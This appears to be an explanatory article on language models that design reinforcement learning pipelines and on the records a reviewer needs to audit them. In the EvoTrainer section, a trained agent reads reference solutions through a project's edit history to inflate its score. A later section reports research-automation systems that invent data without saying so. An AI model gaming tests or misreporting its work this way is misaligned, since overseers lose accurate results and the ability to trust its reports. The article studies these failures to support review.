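# Automated reinforcement learning when no researcher inspects the generated algorithm

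## Reinforcement learning and the design decisions that are now automated

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program takes an action, receives a number that rates the outcome, and adjusts itself to increase the total of these numbers over time. Researchers have used it to train robot controllers and programs that play Go and Atari games.

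Designing the training means choosing what information the program gets, writing the code that produces the rating, and picking the procedure that turns experience into adjustments. For most of the field's history, researchers did this by hand. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now write each of these parts, start the training, read the results and revise the design. The resulting agent may work well even though no person has read the algorithm that produced it. Anyone who has to rely on the agent must then either read the algorithm afterward or find another reason to trust the agent.

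### A robot, a waypoint and a goal

Consider a wheeled robot that must travel from one corner of a room to a charging dock in the opposite corner. On the way, it must cross a marker on the floor, the waypoint.

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means the robot's position, heading and speed, and whether it has crossed the waypoint. The *observation* is the part of the state that the robot's controller receives, perhaps a camera image and a few distance readings. If the designer leaves out whether the robot has crossed the waypoint, a controller without memory gets the same input before and after the crossing and cannot tell when to turn towards the dock. An *action* here is a pair of wheel speeds. The *policy* is the function, usually a neural network, that picks an action from the observation. Training produces the policy, which is also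 called the "trained agent".

Researchers write such a problem as a Markov decision process. Wei, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Agent²*, which describes a system where a language model designs other agents, use the common notation

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma).$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. $\mathcal{P}$ gives the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state; for the robot it bundles together motors, friction and walls. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, however the robot got there. $\mathcal{R}$ is the *reward function*, the code that gives the agent a number $r_t$ after each step $t$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, sets how much later rewards count. Together they define the discounted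 return,

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t,$$

and the aim of training is a policy whose expected return is as large as possible.

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for reaching the dock and gets there at step 50. With $\gamma = 0.99$, those points are worth about 6 at the start. With $\gamma = 0.9$, they are worth about 0.05, so the dock has little influence on the robot's first moves. Lower discount factors can make learning converge faster but risk producing short-sighted policies, according to work reviewed in *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* (Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues, 2022).

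Because the return is a sum of rewards over time, a reward function can look sensible line by line and still reward the wrong behavior. Suppose the designer adds 1 point for every step the robot spends on the waypoint, to draw it there. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no time limit, a robot that stays on the waypoint forever collects $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ points, far more than the reward for reaching the dock, so the best policy under that reward function never reaches the dock.

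The *learning rule*, or update rule, is the procedure that turns experience into changes in the policy's parameters. In Q-learning, one of the simplest, the program keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, which ends in a new state $s'$, it adjusts the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right].$$

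The first time the robot reaches the dock, the estimate for its last move goes up. On later trips, the estimate for the move before that rises too, and so on back towards the start. The step size $\alpha$ is a *hyperparameter*, a setting that someone fixes outside the learning process, and in practice so is $\gamma$.

Last, the *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's initial weights and the robot's exploratory moves. It can greatly affect the result. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) trained the same program with three seeds on a simulated robot arm that must pick up and place an object. The returns were 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9.

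### What the designer decides

The decisions come up in roughly the order below, which follows Parker-Holder and colleagues with evaluation added at the end.

| Decision | In the robot task | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Points for the dock, the waypoint, collisions | Which behaviour counts as best |
| Observations | Camera, distances, a "waypoint crossed" flag | Which situations the policy can tell apart |
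| Actions | Exact wheel speeds, or only left, right and forward | What the robot can do, and how hard it is to begin learning |
| Training environment | Room layouts, friction, starting points | Which situations the policy gets practice in |
| Learning rule | Q-learning or one of its many rivals | How experience changes the policy |
| Network architecture | Number and width of layers | Which policies are possible at all |
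| Hyperparameters | Step size, discount factor, amount of data per update | Speed and stability of learning, and how far ahead rewards count |
| Evaluation | Share of test trips that reach the dock by way of the waypoint | Which candidate design wins |

The *pipeline* is everything in the table, from task description to trained agent. The *score* is the single number used to choose among candidate designs.

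Parker-Holder and colleagues put the designer's job into one formula. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters and $\zeta$ for all the design choices that remain open. Then the problem is

$$\max_{\zeta} f(\zeta, \theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\max_{\theta} J(\theta; \zeta),$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $f$ is the score. The inner problem is ordinary training. The outer problem is design, and for decades a person solved it by changing something, waiting for the run to finish and looking at the learning curve. Nothing forces $f$ and $J$ to agree. In the robot task $J$ adds up points, while $f$ might count completed trips, and a design that parks the robot on the waypoint would do splendidly on one and score zero on the other.

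Small choices in $\zeta$ can matter as much as well-known ones. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, built one agent with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 250,000 copies of it on five simulated bodies that learn to hop, walk or run. Rescaling the values that one of the networks learns to predict was crucial on two bodies but significantly hurt performance on a third. Making the initial weights in the policy's last layer smaller raised performance on the humanoid body by 66%. Publications rarely mention how the policy was initialised, so a researcher who read only the published description of an algorithm could easily miss what made it work.

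### Tuning, meta-learning and code generation

Programs can take over the outer problem in ways that leave very different things behind for a reader.

Tuning is the most modest form of automation. People write the reward function and the learning rule, and a search program tries out settings. The result is a familiar algorithm with new settings. In machine learning generally, tuning is part of AutoML (automated machine learning). The reinforcement learning counterpart is AutoRL, although surveys now use that name for automating any part of the pipeline. AlphaGo, the Go program, improved significantly when its developers tuned it with Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses the results so far to pick the next settings to try.

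Meta-learning trains the learning rule itself. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) contrasted this with the existing rules, which people had found by hand over years of research. Its method learned an entire update rule, including both what the agent should predict and how it should learn from the prediction. In such systems the rule is usually a neural network, so there is no equation to look up.

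In code generation, a language model with its tools, the *generator*, writes parts of the pipeline as ordinary source code, trains an agent with them, reads the score and revises the code. Testing each candidate requires a training run, so good guesses are valuable. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, note that searches led by language models typically test tens of candidate algorithms, whereas an earlier blind search over formulas needed 30,000 for a single run. The generator can work on one part of the pipeline or on all of it. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that rewrites only the learning rule and keeps the network and training settings fixed. The search also prohibits several textbook mechanisms, to see whether new rules emerge. The system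 of Wei and colleagues covers observations, actions, reward, choice of algorithm, network and settings.

A person could read the generated code, but not the agent it produces. The robotics survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) points out that a language model may write the reward or the training environment, but "what ships is still weights", the millions of numbers inside the policy network.

This research began well before the current interest in it. Parker-Holder and colleagues trace effective methods back to work by Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton in 1981, and by 2002 other researchers were evolving the structure of neural networks along with their weights. The report on AlphaGo's tuning came out in 2018, as did Evolved Policy Gradients, an early system that learned the objective an agent trains on. The learned update rule of Oh, Hessel and colleagues followed in 2020 and 2021, along with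 searches that assembled learning algorithms from libraries of basic operations.

Language models entered automated reinforcement learning mainly as a way to write reward functions. The Eureka system (2024) generated reward code that outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. A later revision of the overview *Automated Reinforcement Learning* (Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues, 2022) includes this result. *Agent²* appeared in September 2025. Later that year, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published DiscoRL in *Nature*, a rule represented as a neural network that outperforms many hand-designed ones.

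By October 2026, Li and colleagues had reported that language-model rewrites of three standard algorithms improved the average return on all 26 task-algorithm combinations tested. Median gains ranged from 32% to 84% over the team's own plain implementations. On nine tasks where the search started from strong open-source code instead, the median gain was 2.6%. Automated design clearly works, but a large gain may be due more to the starting point than to the generated algorithm.

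### What inspection meant before automation

Inspection means that a person reads a design closely enough to say what it does and why. In ordinary research, the author wrote the code, colleagues might read it, reviewers judged the paper, and occasionally someone reran the experiment. Each step gave someone a chance to inspect the design, but inspection was inconsistent even before automation.

Someone who writes code by hand has been through every line, but may still not understand what the lines do together. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, of whom 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then gave 30 experts a toy problem in which an agent on a small grid should spend as much time as possible fed. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and food and water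 are in different corners. The reward function consisted of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty, yet 53% of the experts wrote reward functions whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended. Their mistake was the same as in the bonus for standing on the waypoint. Booth and colleagues found that the experts tended to rate how good each situation was, whereas the algorithm adds the ratings up over time.

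Publication did not reliably catch such errors. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight simple sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found prevalent flaws. Colleagues who read each other's work leave few records, so it is hard to judge how thorough they are. Peer review is better documented, because NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, surveyed its reviewers in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that reviewers indicated in 5,298 responses that a submission came with code, and in 2,255 (43%) that they had looked at it, which may not mean they checked it carefully. Most submissions had no code at that stage.

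Even fewer papers were rerun. Volunteers in the same year's reproducibility challenge signed up to redo 173 papers, roughly one in eight of those the conference accepted. Pineau and colleagues also cite an attempt to replicate 255 machine learning papers, which succeeded for 63.5%. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, so the gap probably overstates the value of asking. Still, it suggests that papers omit much of what one needs to know about an algorithm, which then has to come from the person who built it. A generated pipeline may have no such person, so the code and the generator's records have to contain all of that information.

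An unread algorithm should therefore be compared with a human-written one that its author partly understood and few others had looked at. Automation removes the author, who was the most reliable reader but, judging by the grid experiment, not a very reliable one.

### Understanding, reproducing and predicting

Asking whether anyone has checked a generated algorithm combines questions that have separate answers. One is whether a person can understand the code well enough to say what each part does and why it is there. Another is whether the result can be reproduced, which Pineau and colleagues use to mean redoing the experiment with the same data and tools and getting the same outcome. A third is whether anyone can predict what the agent will do, including in situations that training did not cover.

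Reproducibility, readability and consistent performance across seeds are separate properties, and an algorithm can have one without the others. The DiscoRL team made its agents, environments and discovery process deterministic and saved their states along the way, which Oh and colleagues (2025) say makes the work fully reproducible. Anyone with enough computing power can regenerate the rule exactly, but it is a neural network with no equations to read. The program that returned 2.9 on one seed and 2,887.3 on another is source code that any programmer can read, but a single rerun with a new seed could make it look like a success or a failure.

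Prediction is the hardest of the three to derive from the other two. The experts in the grid task completely understood their reward functions in the narrow sense, since each consisted of four numbers they had picked themselves, but more than half were wrong about the behaviour those numbers favoured. Someone could read every line of the robot's pipeline, rerun the training and obtain a policy with identical weights, and still not know what the robot will do when somebody leaves a chair on the waypoint.

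## Reconstructing what the language model built and decided

A reviewer who receives a trained agent and its code can see what the pipeline contains, but usually not how each part was chosen. A discount factor of 0.97 might be a library's default, a number someone typed into a prompt, or the value kept after five attempts. The reviewer therefore has to work out which choices were open, who or what made each one, and why. Published systems differ a lot in how much of this information a reviewer can recover.

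### How Agent² designs an agent

Agent², Wei and colleagues' system, is a good first case because it covers nearly the whole pipeline and its prompts are public. The generator is Claude Sonnet 3.7, and a program prompts it and runs the code it returns.

The work starts with a *problem analysis*. The user supplies a task description, the environment's code and any extra constraints, and the model turns these into a structured text on goals, constraints and likely difficulties. Later prompts include this text, but no step in the published procedure has the model correct it. If the task were to "cross the waypoint on the way to the dock" and the analysis described the waypoint as optional, the prompts for the observations, the actions and the reward would all contain that error.

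The model then rewrites the environment with three functions. One turns the raw state into observations, another translates the policy's actions into commands, and the last computes the reward. The reward function takes the new observations and actions as inputs, so a reviewer has to read all three functions together. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) also generated observations and rewards, and found that optimising only one of the two failed catastrophically on at least one domain.

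Agent² picks an existing algorithm from a list of candidates rather than inventing a learning rule as some evolutionary systems do. The prompt offers four layer types, six activation functions and three normalisation methods for the network. It allows at most five changes to the settings at a time. Each change must come with a reason, and must be under 30% unless training has a critical stability problem.

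Both halves of the design go through a refinement loop. For the environment functions, it runs as follows:

1. Insert the functions into the training program and check that they work there. If they fail, send the error message to the model and ask for a repair.
2. Train an agent.
3. Summarise the training measurements in a short report.
4. Obtain a score $S$, and keep the candidate if $S$ beats the best score so far.
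5. Send the model the report, the problem analysis, the current code and the training history, and ask for a better version.

The loop for the algorithm, network and settings is the same, except that it skips the check in step 1. In most experiments each loop ran for five rounds.

The check in step 1 catches code that fails to run. The bonus for standing on the waypoint made parking there the robot's best policy, but it is valid Python and would pass. The reward prompt includes an instruction to avoid reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how it is measured, without doing the intended task. But if the model writes a bad design anyway and it passes step 1, only the score can stop it.

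### Which reward the score uses

Wei and colleagues never define $S$. If it is the total generated reward, the generator can raise it by increasing the points awarded. A candidate that gave the robot 1,000 points for docking instead of 10 would win even if the robot drove no better. If $S$ is the total under the environment's original reward, the generated function only guides training, and candidates are selected using a reward that people wrote.

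The published results suggest that performance was scored with the original reward. On two simulated walking tasks, an algorithm called SAC has the same scores before and after the environment rewrite: 3,517.41 on Hopper and 4,730.53 on Walker2d. The program seems to have kept the original design because no rewrite beat it, and that comparison makes sense only if all the designs were scored on the same scale. For battles in the game StarCraft, the reported figures are win rates, which don't depend on the reward function.

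Still, this is an inference from reported results, and the program may have used a different number to select candidates. The model's feedback comes from measurements logged during training, when the agent was earning the generated reward. Only the evaluation code could confirm which number the program used, so it is the first file for a reviewer to request, ahead of the reward function.

### What the gains were measured against

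The baselines are the original environments with the default settings of XuanCe, an open-source reinforcement learning library. The final designs beat them on all 19 combinations of task and algorithm. In the stage-by-stage figures, rewriting the environment helped in 17 of the 19, and adjusting the algorithm, network or settings helped further in 12. Wei and colleagues give slightly different percentages in their text, 83% and 67%.

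The size of the gain varies widely. On Hopper, the PPO algorithm's score rose from 3,304.0 to 3,444.6, or about 4%. On the simulated humanoid, the TD3 algorithm reached 5,425.5, about fifteen times the 354.8 that Wei and colleagues measured with XuanCe's defaults and about ten times XuanCe's own published figure of 547.8. But the defaults of another library, Tianshou, reached 5,189.5 on the same task, so the generated design scored less than 5% higher than publicly available settings.

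Wei and colleagues attribute the poor baseline to an unsuitable default configuration. But the whole improvement appeared when the generator rewrote the observations, actions and reward, and later rounds of tuning the settings added nothing. The configuration could still have been the problem, since rescaled observations or rewards can make up for a badly chosen setting. A reviewer would want to restore the original functions one at a time to see which mattered.

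The results list PPO, TD3 and SAC separately, so they also don't show whether the generator would have picked the right one automatically. Each final figure is the best of up to ten rounds. Because returns vary so much between seeds, taking the highest of several runs can produce an apparent gain even if every design is equally good.

### A readable model of the task

To make the design easier to follow, *A-LAMP* (Je-Gal, Yi and Lee, 2025) has language models write a formal model of the task before any code. Separate prompts extract the known quantities, the objective, the variables and the constraints, and turn them into equations. Further prompts define the states, actions and rewards and then produce the program. Each step leaves text, equations or code that a person can read. The language models also rate their confidence in some steps, recheck those they rate low, and may ask a person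 for clarification.

In one test task, a radio base station must choose which of four users may transmit in each time slot. With rechecking, all 20 trials produced a correct formal model and code that ran, but only 9 produced a successful policy. An inventory task yielded 20 correct models, 11 working programs and 6 successful policies. GPT-4o on its own produced only 4 successful policies out of 20 on the radio task and 1 on the inventory task. Some of its code ran without errors but, according to Je-Gal and colleagues, was trivial and disconnected from the task.

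The case studies in *A-LAMP* come from trials that counted as successes but still contain errors a reader can spot. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the constraints require the cart's velocity to be non-negative, which would prevent it from moving left. Training worked anyway, presumably because the program used a standard cart-pole environment without that constraint.

The radio model is more worrying. Its reward formula is

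$$R_t = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{P \cdot g_t}{N \cdot B}\right),$$

where $B$ is the bandwidth, $P$ the transmission power, $g_t$ the chosen user's channel gain and $N$ the noise density. The model gives the gain in decibels, between −80 and −30, and the task description gives the noise as −106. Put in as they stand, the two negative numbers cancel and the *weakest* channel gets the highest reward. The code may convert the decibels first, but the formal model doesn't mention a conversion. Je-Gal and colleagues did find that the trained policy came close to always picking the user with the highest rate, which is the best possible policy here. If the environment computed those rates with the faulty formula, though, the comparison would come out just as well.

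The description of the inventory task mentions penalties for lost sales, but neither it nor the list of known quantities includes an amount. The reward formula still subtracts a penalty for each unit of unmet demand, so the code must have contained some number. That number influences how much stock the policy holds, but the formal model doesn't show what it was or where it came from.

So a readable model helps only if someone compares it with the code. A reviewer who read only the equations would reject the cart-pole design over a harmless error and learn nothing about the penalty. The successor system, ARPG, stores all intermediate texts, equations and code in a logbook that experts can inspect and edit (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs as MDP Designers*), but no expert intervened in the published tests. A checklist review starts only when the language model rates its own confidence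 below a threshold, so confident mistakes don't get that review.

### A history of versions

*EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides a fuller record. The agents in training are themselves language models, which learn to solve mathematics problems, write programs or repair software. The generator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, examines the results after each training run and proposes a change to the reward, the data or the settings for the next version. It also rewrites its own analysis tools when they can't explain a result.

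A ledger stores the ancestry of every version, the exact changes to its code and settings, and the decision to keep, drop or merge it. By default each version changes one thing, which makes it easier to tell what caused an improvement. Someone who reads the final reward for software repair can therefore find out why it has the form

$$r = \text{CR} + 0.1\,\text{IF} + 0.1\,\text{SBE} + 0.15\,\text{ETT}.$$

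CR stands for passing the hidden tests, IF for following instructions, SBE for searching the code before editing it and ETT for testing after an edit. The last weight was changed because an earlier version used 0.1 for both SBE and ETT, and many attempts tied on reward. The training method uses only differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, so the model could learn nothing from ties.

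The ledger also records failed designs. In one branch, the generator multiplied the reward by a factor that fell from 1 to 0.7 as an attempt grew longer, to encourage efficiency. The model learned to stop after a single turn, and its success rate dropped from 21.3% to zero within 150 training steps. A comparison branch without the factor did not collapse. Someone who saw only the final design might well suggest adding an efficiency bonus, without knowing that one had already failed.

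The most important entry concerns an early version that appeared to solve 48.80% of the software tasks. An analysis of its behaviour showed that it was running commands that display a project's edit history, where it could read the reference solutions. After Chen and colleagues removed that access, the score fell to 31.04%. By score alone, the cheating version would have beaten the final one, which reached 38.16%.

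In EvoTrainer, people set up the workspace, approve each training run and confirm which versions to promote or drop. But the generator does the analysis and revises the analysis tools without their approval. Whoever confirms a promotion may see mainly the evidence that the generator collected in favour of its own recommendation. An auditor would need the version of the analysis tools used for each decision, because a later version might have led to a different decision.

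EvoTrainer did significantly better than the same team's best hand-engineered setup on the larger software model and on mathematics. The two did not differ significantly on the smaller software model or on programming puzzles. Each version had only one training seed, so the ledger can show why the generator kept a change but not that the change would help again.

### Environments written by a language model

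Agent² starts from an existing environment. When a language model also writes the environment, it determines what the agent practises on and when an attempt ends. Radji, Michel and Piteau (2025) tried this in *OCTAX* with small arcade games for CHIP-8, a 1970s virtual computer whose programs keep scores and other values in 16 memory slots called registers.

To test whether a language model could read such games, they first gave GPT-4o mini the code of 21 existing ones and asked it to write functions that return the score and detect the end of the game. Its score function matched the human version for 12 games, but its end-of-game function matched for only 4. It usually missed compound conditions, such as a game that ends when the player runs out of lives or gets far enough, even though they had prompted it to look for them. A function that differs from the human one can still be valid, so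 these figures may understate the model's ability. Radji and colleagues concluded that the model can recover simple rewards but still needs human oversight.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, then wrote a new target-shooting game at three levels of difficulty. A compiler returned errors until the code was valid, and training runs showed that agents could learn to play, with average returns of about 10, 9 and 8 points from the easiest level to the hardest. The prompt also required the model to store the score and the end-of-game signal in clear, consistent places, which takes little effort and makes generated code easier to audit.

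Those checks did not catch everything. In the easiest level, a comment gives the range of a target's horizontal position as 0 to 55. But CHIP-8's random-number instruction masks out bits, and with the mask in the code, no target can start in columns 8 to 15, 24 to 31 or 40 to 47. The vertical positions have a similar gap in the middle of the screen. The game compiled, and agents trained on it scored 10 out of 10 without ever practising on the missing positions.

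### What people still supplied

Wei and colleagues describe their system as working "without human intervention", which is true of the loops once they have started. Before that, people wrote the task description, the environment and its original reward, the list of algorithms, the menu of network parts, the reference settings and the limit on rounds. The prompts also contain expert advice, such as a usual range of 0.97 to 0.995 for the discount factor and the recommendation to adjust the learning rate first.

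The original reward is probably the most important of these contributions. If the score depends on it, Agent² works because researchers had already defined success for walking robots and StarCraft battles. A company that wants a robot for its own warehouse has no such benchmark, so someone has to define success there, and all the automated decisions depend on that definition.

The other systems rely on people for different things. Je-Gal and colleagues told A-LAMP which learning algorithm to use, and in one task the description already contained the reward. For the CHIP-8 games, people supplied a programming manual, two tutorials, a complete example game and the idea for the new game. The automation is still real, but a reviewer who took "fully automated" literally would not think to question these human choices.

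### Who decided what, and which records to demand

For an agent designed by Agent², the decisions were distributed as follows.

| Decision | Who or what made it | What could have stopped a bad choice | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description and constraints | The user | No automatic check | The text |
| Original environment and reward | People who built the benchmark | Other researchers' experience with it | Source code |
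| Problem analysis | Generator, once | A poor score later on | Structured text |
| Observations and actions | Generator | Check that the code runs, then the score | Code and design note |
| Reward function | Generator | Check that the code runs, then the score if it uses the original reward | Code and design note |
| Learning algorithm | Generator, from a list that people wrote | The score | Short rationale |
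| Network and settings | Generator, within limits in the prompt | The limits, then the score | Configuration file with reasons |
| Definition of the score | People, presumably | Nothing described | Evaluation code, if available |
| Winning candidate | Program, by highest score | Nothing; no person confirms it | Winning design; losing ones only if someone saves the history |
| End of the search | Program, within a round limit that people set | Nothing described | Number of rounds |

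The score appears in most rows of the third column, so if it measures the wrong thing, nearly all of the protection fails at once. EvoTrainer also involves a person in launching each run and choosing the winner, and it analyses behaviour without relying on the score.

The last column is mostly the generator's own explanations. They are useful because they include predictions, such as how a reward should affect learning, that a reviewer can compare with the training curves. But they don't prove that the stated reasons led to the choices.

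*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) shows how much the records matter. It studied two systems that carry out machine learning research and write it up. Both occasionally invented datasets or used only part of the data supplied, without mentioning it in their write-ups. A language model checking for such faults was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished write-ups, about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

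Whatever the law may require, a reviewer should insist on at least these records:

- **The starting point:** the task description, all prompts, the original environment, and the names and versions of the language model and software libraries.
- **The evaluation code**, including which reward the score uses and whether the generator could read or change it.
- **Every candidate in order**, with its score, including those that crashed or lost. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the winner was the best of three or of three hundred.
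- **The changes from one candidate to the next**, with the reason that the generator gave before it saw the result.
- **The run log**, the full record of the generator's commands, outputs and written reasoning.
- **The origin of every number that the task description left open**, such as the penalty in the inventory task.
- **The analysis tools in use at each decision**, if the generator could revise them.
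- **The seeds, training curves and settings of the baseline** as well as the winner, since a weak baseline can account for most of a gain.
- **The human approvals:** who gave them, what evidence they had in front of them, and what they turned down.

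## Reading the generated learning rule

Once a reviewer has the records, they can examine the learning rule itself, which may be source code, a short formula or a neural network. Source code shows every step but not always why the steps work. A reviewer can sometimes check a formula against a theorem. Readers can learn almost nothing from a neural network's weights, so researchers learn about such rules mostly through experiments.

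### A search over source code

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Alkis Sygkounas, Amy Loutfi and Andreas Persson tried to find learning rules unlike the textbook ones. Their search resembles selective breeding. It keeps separate populations of programs, called islands, and a language model writes the first programs on each island. The search then repeats four steps:

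1. Pick an existing rule and have the language model rewrite one of its components (65% of the time), or pick two rules and have it combine them (35%). For a combination, the search prefers parents that score well and whose code differs, because near-identical parents produce near-identical offspring.
2. Train agents with the new rule on five tasks, with five seeds each, which makes 25 training runs.
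3. Turn the results into one score, called the fitness.
4. Admit the new rule if its fitness is at least the island's average, and drop the worst rule on the island.

Each island produced 24 candidates per generation for ten generations, for a total of 240 candidates and 6,000 training runs per island. The paper does not give the number of islands. One generation took about 30 hours on four graphics processors. Sygkounas and colleagues ran the whole search twice with GPT-5.2, reaching a fitness of 0.65 to 0.69, and twice with Claude 4.5 Opus, reaching 0.37 to 0.47. They kept only the best rule from each GPT-5.2 search.

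The fitness of a rule $f$ is

$$F(f) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \min\Bigl(1,\ \max\Bigl(0,\ \frac{B_i - \ell_i}{h_i - \ell_i}\Bigr)\Bigr), \qquad B_i = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} \max_{t} R_{i,s,t}.$$

Here $R_{i,s,t}$ is the return on task $i$ with seed $s$ at the $t$-th test during training, so $B_i$ averages the best test result from each of the five seeds. The low and high reference returns $\ell_i$ and $h_i$ put all tasks on a scale from 0 to 1.

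The maximum over $t$ matters most in this formula. The program tested each agent every 5,000 steps and counted only the best result, so a run of a million steps had 200 chances to produce a good one. A rule whose agents swing between 0 and 240 would beat one whose agents stay at 200.

This mattered because both winning rules were often unstable. Sygkounas and colleagues report that agents reached high returns in most tasks but often did not keep them until the end of training. That is tolerable for someone who saves the best version of a policy and stops training there, but a robot that keeps learning in a warehouse would use its latest policy, even if an earlier one was better.

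### Where the evolved rules win and lose

After the search, the language model proposed a range for each numerical setting in the two winning rules. A program tried random settings from those ranges, and the published results are the best it found. The paper describes no comparable tuning for the established algorithms. Picking the top scorers from hundreds of candidates also tends to inflate their scores. Both the tuning and the selection favour the evolved rules in the comparison below. Higher scores are better, including when returns are negative.

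| Task | Used in the search? | Best established algorithm | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Yes | 500.0 (PPO, A2C, DQN) | 500.0 | 500.0 |
| LunarLander | Yes | 250.1 (DQN) | 241.2 | 260.6 |
| MountainCar | Yes | −128.1 (PPO) | −105.8 | −108.7 |
| Acrobot | Yes | −61.9 (DQN) | −90.6 | −78.7 |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 4,988.5 (SAC) | 2,407.9 | 2,103.8 |
| Reacher | No | −2.05 (SAC) | −2.67 | −5.43 |
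| Swimmer | No | 95.0 (PPO) | 247.5 | 219.8 |
| Inverted Pendulum | No | 1,000.0 (PPO, A2C, SAC) | 1,000.0 | 1,000.0 |
| Walker2d | No | 4,595.3 (SAC) | 1,603.8 | 1,297.6 |
| Pusher | No | −25.5 (PPO, SAC) | −27.2 | −39.9 |

An evolved rule has the highest score on three tasks, ties on two and loses on five. The lead on LunarLander is only about 10 points, less than the spread between seeds. The Swimmer result is much more impressive, since the search never used that task and both rules more than doubled the best established score. But SAC scored nearly three times as high as either evolved rule on Walker2d, and about twice as high on HalfCheetah, which the search used.

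### What the two winning rules do

Both rules learn a model of the environment and use it to look a few steps ahead. Neither estimates long-run returns, as Q-learning does.

CG-FPD trains the policy to copy the output of a planner. For each situation, the planner samples many short sequences of actions close to what the policy would do now. It runs each sequence through the learned model and gives it a score

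$$S = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\left[\gamma_t \hat r_t + \lambda_s (1 - \hat d_t)\right] - \lambda_c\, c.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in the plan, $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward, $\hat d_t$ is the predicted chance that the episode ends, and $c$ is a penalty for inconsistent predictions. $\gamma_t$ reduces the weight of steps the agent may not reach, and the two $\lambda$s are fixed weights. The planner then samples again around the best sequences, a technique called the cross-entropy method. It averages the *first* actions of the sequences, giving more weight to high-scoring sequences, and the policy learns to produce that average. The warehouse robot, for example, would simulate many short drives and learn the first move of the best ones.

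DF-CWP-CP has no separate planner. It imagines the policy's own next few steps and adjusts the policy directly to make them better. Each imagined step gets a score

$$o_k = c_k(\hat r_k - \lambda_d \hat d_k) - \lambda_r (1 - c_k),$$

where $c_k$, between 0 and 1, is the model's confidence in its predictions. The second term penalises steps that the model is unsure about, so the policy has less to gain from errors in the model. The rule also gives credit for situations in which a small change of action makes a large difference to the score, so that the policy has something to learn from when rewards are rare.

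A careful reader can see from these descriptions that CG-FPD uses the cross-entropy method and trains the policy by imitation, although the initial prompt told the language model not to base its algorithm on cross-entropy methods or imitation learning. The prompt for rewriting rules doesn't repeat those two bans, which may be why CG-FPD uses them. The name is also inconsistent. CG-FPD stands for "Confidence-Guided Forward Policy Distillation" in the main text and "Cross-Entropy Guided Fractal Plan Distillation" in the appendix.

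Reading the rule can also suggest tests. The credit that DF-CWP-CP gives for influential actions doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good. A robot next to an obstacle, where a slight turn decides whether it crashes, has a lot of influence over what happens next. A robot trained with this rule might therefore learn to drive too close to obstacles, and a reviewer could test for that.

A reasonable prediction from reading the rule can be wrong. CG-FPD looks only a few steps ahead, so a reader would expect it to improve with an estimate of what happens after the plan ends. When Sygkounas and colleagues added one, peak performance fell on all three tasks they tried, with a drop from 241.2 to 194.7 on LunarLander. Results varied less between seeds, though.

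CG-FPD also has the best MountainCar result in the table, which is even harder to explain. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to reach a flag on a hill, and it receives a reward of −1 at every step until it gets there. According to the appendix, the planner uses normalised rewards, which the program computes by subtracting the median reward and dividing by the spread. When every reward is −1, the median is also −1 and every normalised reward is zero. The only positive term left in the planner's score is the bonus for not ending the episode, so reaching the flag would lower the score.

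Something else in the program must therefore produce the behaviour. It may be one of the extra training objectives that the paper mentions but doesn't define, such as one for "diversity". The paper prints equations for the rules but not their code, which a reviewer would need in this case. The reviewer would be right not to accept the description as a full account of why the rule works.

### Reading every winner in a large search

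Li and colleagues read the source files for the winning version of SAC on each of 17 tasks. They described every component from the function itself and ignored the language model's summary of its changes. This was sensible because all 17 programs contain a section, inherited from a template, for a different type of algorithm. That section never runs under SAC, but a reader who skimmed the files could easily credit it for the results.

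Reading the generated code explained a disappointing result on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The search had improved the average return by only 1.4%, which could mean that the task was hard or that the search had gone badly. The code showed that three of the five components had never changed. When Li and colleagues started again from a stronger program, the gain was 27.3%.

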